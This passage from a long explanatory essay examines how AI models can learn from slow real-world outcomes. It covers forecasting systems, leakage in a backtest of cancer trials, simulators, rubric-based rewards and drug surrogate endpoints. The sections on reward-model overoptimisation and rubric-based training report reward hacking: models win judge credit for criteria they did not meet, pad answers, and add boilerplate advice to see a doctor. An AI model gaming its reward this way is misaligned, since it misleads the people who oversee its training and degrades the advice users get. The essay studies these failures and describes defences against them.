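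At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates a Brier reward for each attempt and adds it to the stored record. It then uses GRPO to update the model from the completed records. On average, 35.65 per cent of questions have no usable answer by then, because a website is late to update or an event has been postponed. The system discards these questions. At that rate, eight days of training would use about 2,600 outcomes.

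Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days, saved a daily copy of each, and tested all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and Brier scores and calibration improved. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had been trained only on yes-or-no questions. In some cases they beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

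Some of this improvement may have come from learning to find other people's forecasts, because the models could read betting sites. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price from leading models worsened the models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. A model can score well by copying the odds, but that won't help with a decision nobody is betting on.

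### Days and years

FutureWorld shows that a training system can store an attempt, wait for the real-world outcome and learn from it. The wait is only a day, however, and Han and colleagues leave longer delays as an open problem.

AlphaBet, the system in *ALPHABET*, forecasts somewhat further ahead. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events and had it search for evidence and make a new forecast on several dates before each result, which gave 3,965 event-date pairs. The model can therefore learn from several forecasts of the same result, although that result is still only one independent outcome.

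On later events, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. (These scores add up the errors on all possible answers to a question, so they run from 0 to 2.) With only one forecast date per event, the score was 0.668. When Ye and colleagues gave the model the same articles before and after training, its score was about 0.06 better after training. Using articles found by the trained version improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

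| Task | Outcomes used in training | Time from decision or forecast to result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureWorld | About 2,600 | 1 day |
| AlphaBet | 1,028 | Median of 8 days |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | Days to several weeks |
| *Do Your Own Research* | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days |
| Choosing a drug target | None | 10 to 15 years to approval |
| Funding a biotechnology start-up | None | Median of 13.5 years to approval |
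| Choosing a child's teacher | None | About 20 years to adult earnings |

Ten years is about 450 times AlphaBet's median wait. Better-calibrated probabilities might still help with slower questions, but none of these projects tested forecasts years ahead, and it is disputed whether even human experts can make useful forecasts that far out.

Old cases could provide outcomes that took years, but the model must then also be old, or at least trained without recent data. The model behind AlphaBet came out in July 2025, and its training questions start in August 2025 so that the answers could not be in the data it had already been trained on. Questions chosen this way can so far cover outcomes that took a little over a year at most. To learn from a ten-year outcome in the same way, a model would need a training cutoff of 2016 or earlier.

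Researchers have begun to build such models. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces a family with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes back much further. But the DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size developers would want. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes results from such models as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable. It is also hard to guarantee that the training data contains no later text. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

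For now, a developer who wants to use ten-year outcomes has to choose between a weak model whose training data predates the results and a strong one whose training data may include them.

### An audit of 675 cancer trials

A strong model can learn the result of a past case without seeing the question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that text written after the forecast date, but before the training cutoff, reflects what happened in between. Search engines also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, that returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article is relevant to that date only because of what happened in Washington in 2021.

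Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured how much this matters in medicine. In October, Fezzi asked four models for the probability that each of 675 phase III cancer trials would run to completion. All the trials had started after 2015, and 166 had stopped early. The models saw each trial's design as recorded on ClinicalTrials.gov, without the title or registry number.

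Fezzi scored the forecasts mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen completed trial a higher chance of completion than a randomly chosen stopped trial. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.923.

Part of that score came from the number of patients enrolled. For a stopped trial, the registry gives the number who had enrolled by the time it stopped, so a low number hints that the trial stopped early. The median completed trial enrolled 102 per cent of its planned number, and the median stopped trial 47 per cent. The planned number, which is all that is known at the start, predicted the result no better than guessing. A standard statistical model that Fezzi trained on earlier trials relied mainly on this leak, scoring 0.716 with actual enrolment and 0.556 without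 it. Claude relied on it much less and scored 0.899 without it.

Fezzi then tested whether the models recognised the trials. From the design alone, without enrolment, Claude gave the correct eight-digit registry number for 69 per cent of them, far too many to be guesses. With only the registry number and title, its AUC was 0.887, almost as high as with the whole design.

A fairer test needs trials that ended too recently for the models to know the results. Fezzi found 136 other cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or terminated after GPT-5.5's training cutoff of 1 December 2025. Claude's AUC on these was 0.722.

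| Model | Training cutoff | 675 trials, full record | 675 trials, no enrolment | 136 trials settled from December 2025 | The 43 of these settled from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not stated | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.574 | 0.634 |

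The drop from 0.92 to 0.72 doesn't measure memory alone. The later test left out enrolment, so the like-for-like drop is from 0.899 to 0.72. The newer trials may also be harder to predict, and 93 of the 136 were settled before Claude's own cutoff, so Claude could have seen those results.

This overlap let Fezzi check whether memory explains Claude's lead over GPT-5.5. If it does, the lead should be largest on the 93 trials whose results only Claude could have seen. The lead was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. That is evidence against memory, but only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early, and training data usually contain little about the last months before a cutoff. Some forecasting ability does seem to remain, since an AUC of 0.722 is better than guessing.

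A model can rank trials well and still give them poor probabilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent for 85 per cent of the trials. Its AUC on the full record was well above chance, but its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 obtained by giving every trial the same probability based on earlier completion rates.

Even perfect forecasts of which trials will be completed would be little help in predicting which drugs work. Of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full data set, 15.7 per cent were reported as stopped for lack of efficacy and 28.1 per cent for trouble recruiting patients. A trial also counts as completed if it runs to its planned end and shows that the drug does nothing, as could happen with the large rentosertib trial.

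Leaks like these can do more harm in training than in testing, because every reward for using one teaches the model to rely on it. Fezzi recommends comparing each field with its earlier versions in the registry, which only requires downloading them. It is harder to measure whether a model remembers an outcome. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models about past economic growth and gave them only a date. Models trained on text from before the events still reached an AUC of up to 0.64 by using general expectations about dates and eras. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers the answer, and a fair test needs to compare it with models that can't have seen the answer.

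### Choices that nobody made

Even records without leaks would cover only the choices people made. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses records of the treatments clinicians gave to train a language model to propose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records include how each patient's hospital stay ended, but not how it would have ended with a different treatment.

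If doctors gave 980 of 1,000 similar sepsis patients treatment A and the other 20 treatment B, and about half of each group survived, the standard error of the survival rate would be 1.6 percentage points for A and 11 for B. A model could easily rank B above A because a few patients survived by chance. If no doctor tried treatment C, any estimate of its effect from these records is a guess based on other treatments. Even the comparison of A with B is fair only if the records include whatever made doctors choose B, which was the difficulty in Zhang's example of the hidden trait.

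*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) turns old patient records into a training environment where a model gathers information about a patient before recommending a treatment. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters earned a higher reward than GPT-5.2. The paper calls the reward only partially verifiable, and old records cannot show whether a patient would have lived longer with the treatment the model recommended.

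Choosing drug targets presents the same problem. Outcomes are known only for the proteins that companies pursued. A model trained on those cases might learn to recognise a poor choice among familiar options, but it would get no reward for identifying a good target that everyone had overlooked.

### Forecasting an outcome and bringing it about

All these forecasting systems learn from events they can't influence. Ye and colleagues assume this in their proofs, and Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes in *Future-as-Label* as outside the model's control. Professionals are paid to change outcomes, and a system that forecasts well may not help them do that.

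Suppose a model gives every drug that enters phase I a 10 per cent chance of approval. If about one in ten succeeds, its average Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. That is far better than any score the trained forecasters achieved on their yes-or-no questions, but the model's forecasts don't distinguish good drugs from bad ones.

A forecaster can also be right for reasons that would mislead a decision-maker. Patients in intensive care die more often than other patients because they are more seriously ill. A model given only a patient's ward should therefore predict a higher probability of death for patients in intensive care. If a hospital closed its intensive care unit because of this forecast, more patients would die.

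One possible remedy is to ask the model to forecast the outcome of each option, then choose the option with the best forecast. But training on records rewards the model for predicting what happened to people who took an option, which can differ from what the option would do for someone else. A model can learn the difference from randomised trials, or from records that include the reasons for each choice.

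The gap is smallest in financial markets, because a small investor's purchase hardly affects how a company performs. The simulated Polymarket bets needed only a probability and a price. But a bettor who can choose how much to bet, as in KellyBench, needs more than a good forecast.

### Simulated outcomes

A simulator could supply results for choices that nobody made. The developer trains a program, often called a world model, to predict how the world responds to actions. Another model is then trained inside this simulation, where ten simulated years might take minutes.

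*Look Back* (2026) tries to make such comparisons fairer. If a game character stood still and the developer wants to know what jumping would have done, an ordinary world model generates a new future after the jump, so any difference in outcome reflects both the jump and luck. A counterfactual world model instead edits the recording of what happened, to keep the luck the same. For a patient, such a model would estimate how the same infection would have developed under another drug. It would still need to have learned the drug's effects from somewhere.

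Researchers have also started to simulate whole economies. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes training language models in these simulations, because the simulated households and firms can adapt to a new policy over a long period. *Economic World Model* (2026) learns household behaviour from real data and calibrates the wider economy to national statistics. In a simulated epidemic, a language model that planned with this simulator achieved 10.29 per cent higher GDP than language models that decided without it. That GDP was also simulated, so the result doesn't show that the plan would work in a real epidemic.

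Other people's reactions are especially hard to simulate. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) trained language models on records of events with several participants, including games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. The models misjudged the effects of actions that nobody had taken. They did far better when the researchers told them what the other participants did, but a minister planning a reform doesn't have that information. Errors also built up as the models predicted further ahead, a serious weakness in a tool meant to replace a ten-year wait.

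Sutton rejects the whole approach because he thinks the world is far too complex to simulate. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he called synthetic data "a big mistake" and said a simulator can't reproduce the wear in a robot's motors, let alone what is going on in other people's minds. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, then adjust their systems for real roads, and that this has worked well.

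Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match the road. He does think agents should learn from simulators that they build from their own experience and correct as they go.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does part of what Javed asks for. Its simulator is a language model that predicts the results of proposed AI experiments from records of real ones. The system runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records, which corrects the simulator on the kind of proposal it is now evaluating. Self-driving cars and AI experiments both provide such corrections quickly. A drug-trial simulator could get some corrections within months, for example on recruitment and side effects, but its survival predictions might be wrong for years before anyone could tell.

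## The case for expert grading, and whether experts learn from late outcomes

A drug trial can take years to produce a result, but an experienced statistician can often see within an hour that it is too small. Supporters of expert grading want to train models on judgements like this. Professionals have already seen how similar work turned out, or have learned it from others, so a model rewarded for work they approve of could benefit from those old outcomes without waiting for new ones.

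### Turning a checklist into a reward

Experts can't mark everything a model writes in training. A single pass through 20,000 questions, with 16 answers to each, produces 320,000 answers. Developers therefore ask experts to write rubrics that list what a good answer should contain, and a language model does the marking. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, uses a well-known set of these rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, which covers 5,000 health conversations.

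Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind to train a model. Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and a judge model sets cⱼ to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall is worth 0.9.

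Suppose a woman in late pregnancy asks about a severe headache. Telling her to get medical help the same day is essential, asking about her eyesight is important, explaining the link with blood pressure is optional, and recommending ibuprofen is a pitfall. An answer that only sends her for help and avoids ibuprofen scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that meets every criterion except sending her for help also scores 0.66. Doctors would not consider these answers equally good, so the weights matter as much as the criteria.

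Gunjal and colleagues got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had when marking answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
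| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4 per cent, so marking seems to make better use of expertise than copying. Expert knowledge also helps the model that writes the rubric, since scores were about four points lower when it had no reference answer. But the expert influences the reward only indirectly, because one model turns the expert's answer into a rubric and another applies the rubric. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini marked the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may have come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

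### The 2022 experiment on reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI had already measured how far a model can safely optimise for a judge's approval. They studied reward models, which learn to imitate people's ratings. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised a language model for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

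The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. With this method, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d replacing the second d in the formula.

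Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour didn't raise the peak gold score, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiment produced no explicit law for the effect of the number of labels, which matters a great deal to a developer who pays specialists by the hour.

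### Medical rubrics in 2026

Rubrics are more explicit than reward models, but a model can still exploit them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. When a training judge credited a criterion that the model had not met at the previous check, the researchers looked at whether all three panel models disagreed.

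With the weak judge, the panel rejected 39 per cent of new credits in medicine early in training and 65 per cent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 per cent. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent across both subjects, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

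A better judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in this experiment, a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the model learned to include more. Its answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate. It could also earn credit by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

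Several later projects have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't as easily learn a template that satisfies them all. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates attempts to exploit a rubric before training starts and repairs the weaknesses it finds. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

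These experiments compare one judge with a better judge. Gao and colleagues used a model of people's ratings as their gold standard, and Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel that agrees with human graders about as well as the graders agree with one another. Neither experiment could show whether patients who follow the approved advice live longer. Expert approval can indicate that only if it tracks real outcomes, and whether it does depends on how the experts learned their trade.

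### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed on two conditions that must hold before anyone should trust a professional's intuition.

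One condition is that the environment has high validity, meaning stable relationships between things people can observe and what happens later. The other is that the professional has had enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, and the test soon shows whether they were right. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's future, its current price would already reflect that information.

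The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, but feedback on long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A pharmacologist might reliably spot a flawed laboratory test but be little better than a novice at choosing a drug target. If that pharmacologist wrote a rubric, it could include both kinds of judgement, and a model trained with it would learn from both.

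The pharmacologist might not notice the difference either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Agreement among experts doesn't establish that they are right either, because graders who learned from the same teachers may share the same mistakes.

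### Kind and wicked environments

Fast, clear feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

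Hogarth calls an environment like this "wicked" because its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it shows which action led to each outcome.

A learning environment can be wicked because the cases people learn from differ systematically from those they will have to judge. An employer who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have done. If the new recruits also get the best mentors, they will do well partly because of the mentoring, and the test will seem to predict performance better than it does. Hiring more people the same way won't correct either error. A drug company has much the same problem if it sees results only for the targets it chose and gives its favourites the most money.

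Delay by itself doesn't make an environment wicked. The paint maker's boards give clear results, although ten winters is far too slow to meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Experiments suggest that people handle even short delays badly, so longer careers might not be enough for experts in slow fields.

### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week they decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain, and an order takes about four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5.

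For *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players included students and senior executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customers never wanted more than eight cases a week, but the amount factory players chose to brew peaked at an average of 32.

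The players' main mistake was to forget about beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares it to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't arrived. On a scale where 0 means ignoring outstanding orders and 1 means counting them fully, the average player scored 0.34. Customer demand changed only once, and the players' own orders caused the rest of the swings. Most players blamed outside events, so they had no reason to change how they ordered.

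Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persisted even when everyone knew the distribution of demand, so uncertainty about customers doesn't fully explain them. Sterman's results come from single games, so they provide little evidence about whether players improve with practice. Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere (2004) report evidence that they do. People can play a 90-minute game many times, but they can't repeat a drug programme that often.

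### Managers who misjudge the wait

A manager can raise output this week by telling staff to skip maintenance, but the breakdowns come months later. A manager who doesn't connect the two will think skipping maintenance worked. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) used a computer simulation with no human participants to study this kind of mistake. A simulated manager divided resources among three activities and tried to learn the best split from the results.

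The manager used one of four learning rules. The simplest did more of whatever had preceded good results, and the most advanced ran a regression whose equation already had the correct form. An earlier version, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, reports that with no delay, the rules achieved between 94 and nearly 100 per cent of the best possible result after 240 periods. A random split that never changed achieved 74.5 per cent.

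The researchers then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the manager still assumed it was immediate. As the delay grew, all four rules eventually did worse than the random split. In many runs the manager settled on a poor split and stopped looking for a better one.

When the manager knew the true delay, all four rules found the best split, so the damage came from crediting results to the wrong decisions. But the simulation kept the manager's belief about the delay fixed, whereas a real manager might question it after enough bad results.

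Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments in which people managed a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both experienced managers and members of the general public towards strategies that paid off quickly, even when other strategies were better. The managers also held on more firmly to their initial beliefs, and they did worse than people without their experience when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected. This matters for grading because developers choose graders for their experience.

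### Psychotherapists and political forecasters

In *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at one clinic. The records covered almost five years per therapist on average, and nearly 18 years for some. As therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less, as measured by the patients' own reports of symptoms. Some therapists did improve, however, and fewer patients dropped out early as therapists gained experience.

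Delay can't be the whole reason, since symptoms can change within weeks. Therapists also get noisy feedback and can't see how a patient would have done otherwise. Fields with slower outcomes usually have these problems too.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts with much longer waits for the outcome. He collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They think this is because large historical events are too complex to forecast. If that is right, faster feedback wouldn't have helped the experts, and expert grades wouldn't help a model.

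Later results are less discouraging. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Expertise therefore helps with some long-range questions, but it would be hard to tell in advance which ones.

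### What a profession can learn

Defenders of expert grading can accept all of this, because professionals don't rely on their own cases alone. A doctor who prescribes a drug for high blood pressure may never find out which patients it saved from a stroke, but knows that it works because other people ran trials with thousands of patients. In this way, a profession can learn from outcomes that no single member could have interpreted.

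Colleagues also pass on skill. The nurses who could spot infections in newborns couldn't at first explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and drew up a list of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a course for new staff. Writing a good rubric similarly involves working out what experts notice and putting it into words.

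A model of an expert can outperform the expert. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the clinician's approach without the day-to-day inconsistency. Sterman found the same in the beer game, where replacing players with a model of their own behaviour cut costs by about 5 per cent. A reward learned from expert grades could also improve on the experts, although it would keep any mistakes they make consistently.

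A profession with good outcome records may do better to use them directly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians' judgement and statistical or other mechanical predictions, mostly in medicine and psychology. The mechanical predictions were clearly better in 63 comparisons and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65.

The case for expert grading is therefore strongest where trials have already settled much of what a grader needs to know, as with common medical treatments. It is weaker for a decision like Insilico's choice of TNIK, because nobody has randomly assigned companies to different ways of choosing targets and compared the resulting drugs. Experts can still tell from biology that some choices are foolish, and a model could learn from a rubric to avoid them.

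### Who follows the cases to the end

Expert grading depends on people who keep learning from outcomes, and automation may leave fewer of them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument about industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators learn to run a process by controlling it themselves and seeing what happens. She warned that automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned this way, and that later generations would not have the same chance.

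The same argument applies to graders. Suppose an investment firm trains a model on its partners' judgements and then lets the model do most of the analysis. The partners would mainly see the deals the model recommends, so they would learn less about the ones it rejects, as with Hogarth's employer and the applicants with low scores. Their successors may never have followed a deal from first meeting to final sale. They could still write rubrics, but they would be passing on the partners' opinions without the experience that used to correct those opinions.

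There is some direct evidence that skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors use every day. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of a related problem, automation bias, in which people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

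None of this measures what happens to judgement about outcomes that take ten years, and a study that did would need a decade or more. If experts stopped following cases today, the delay would also hide the damage for years, because much of what they know in 2026 about ten-year results comes from decisions made in 2016 or earlier. Their knowledge would look as good as ever during that time, and graders would still agree with one another.

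An organisation can avoid this loss by recording outcomes instead of relying on anyone's memory. Algorithms have largely replaced loan officers in deciding who gets a personal loan, and Kahneman and Klein consider the result a clear improvement. A bank finds out about every default on its loans, whether or not a loan officer is still there to learn from it. But a school doesn't automatically find out what its pupils earn at 26, so someone has to decide to collect and pay for that information twenty years after the lesson.

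## Do proxies hold once decisions aim at them? Evidence from drug development

An early measure can stand in for a late outcome only if it still predicts that outcome once people start choosing actions to move the measure. Defenders of validated proxies expect it to predict well enough to be useful, while people who think delay is a hard limit expect it to stop predicting, which would leave learners waiting for the final outcome. Drug development offers a way to check. For decades, companies have chosen drugs by their effect on proxies, regulators have approved many of them on that evidence, and later trials have often shown whether patients lived longer.

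### Where drugs fail

A drug that does well in the laboratory and in animals goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests for a safe dose and phase II for early signs that the drug works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, gives these figures for 2011 to 2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021). The last column is the product of the success rates of the remaining stages.

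| Stage | Average length | Share of drugs that pass | Chance of approval on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 90.6% | 90.6% |

With the laboratory work that comes before phase I, developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion, according to figures quoted by Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

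The last column is a simple value function, in which passing phase II raises a drug's chance of approval from 15 to 52 per cent. But 42 per cent of the drugs that pass phase II fail in phase III. Phase II trials often rely on short-term measures, and some of these failures may happen because the measure was a poor guide to patients' health.

Chance alone could also explain the phase III failures. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drugs in phase II work, and that the trials pass 80 per cent of the working drugs and 15 per cent of the others. Then 16 working drugs and 12 ineffective ones go on to phase III, where the ineffective ones, 43 per cent of the total, fail. These invented figures almost reproduce the real rates without any proxy breaking down. Distinguishing a bad proxy from chance requires a randomised trial that measures both the proxy and the final outcome.

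### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. A causal link was plausible because an extra beat at the wrong moment can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives, and many doctors already prescribed drugs of this kind for that purpose.

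The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether drugs that improved a proxy, the number of extra heartbeats, also prevented deaths. Doctors first tried different drugs and doses on each patient, looking for a combination that reduced extra beats on a monitor by at least 80 per cent. Only patients who reached this target entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to either the drug that had reduced their extra beats or a placebo.

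Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months, in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
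| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989 and continued testing only moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it, and the investigators stopped that part too.

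The likely explanation is that these drugs slow the heart's electrical signals. In muscle that a heart attack has scarred or starved of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and start the kind of rhythm doctors wanted to prevent. This was a clear case of the surrogate paradox. No number of records of untreated patients could have revealed the harm, because the drugs caused it.

Doctors would have struggled to notice the harm in their own practice. Some patients die in the year after a heart attack whatever their treatment, so a doctor who lost one of twelve would have had no reason to blame a drug that had visibly steadied the patient's heartbeat. But the trial exposed the harm in only about two years. Delay mattered less here than confidence in the proxy, which had led many doctors to think the trial was unnecessary.

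### Smaller tumours and longer lives

Cancer drugs provide a much larger sample than one dramatic trial for estimating how often proxies fail. Their trials use three main measures. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) defines response rate as the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30 per cent. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Overall survival is the time until death from any cause. Overall survival and quality of life are the final outcomes here.

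The FDA has offered accelerated approval since 1992. *Modern Clinical Trials* explains that the HIV/AIDS crisis had shown that patients with life-threatening diseases could not wait for conventional trials to finish. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug that improves a proxy "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but it must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA can also grant regular approval based on a proxy known to predict a benefit, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Regular approval doesn't require the company to check whether the benefit appears.

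Elbaz and colleagues traced what happened to all 392 cancer approvals between September 2006 and January 2023.

| What happened | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The drug had extended survival before approval | 87 | 22% |
| Approved on a proxy, and a later trial showed longer survival | 38 | 10% |
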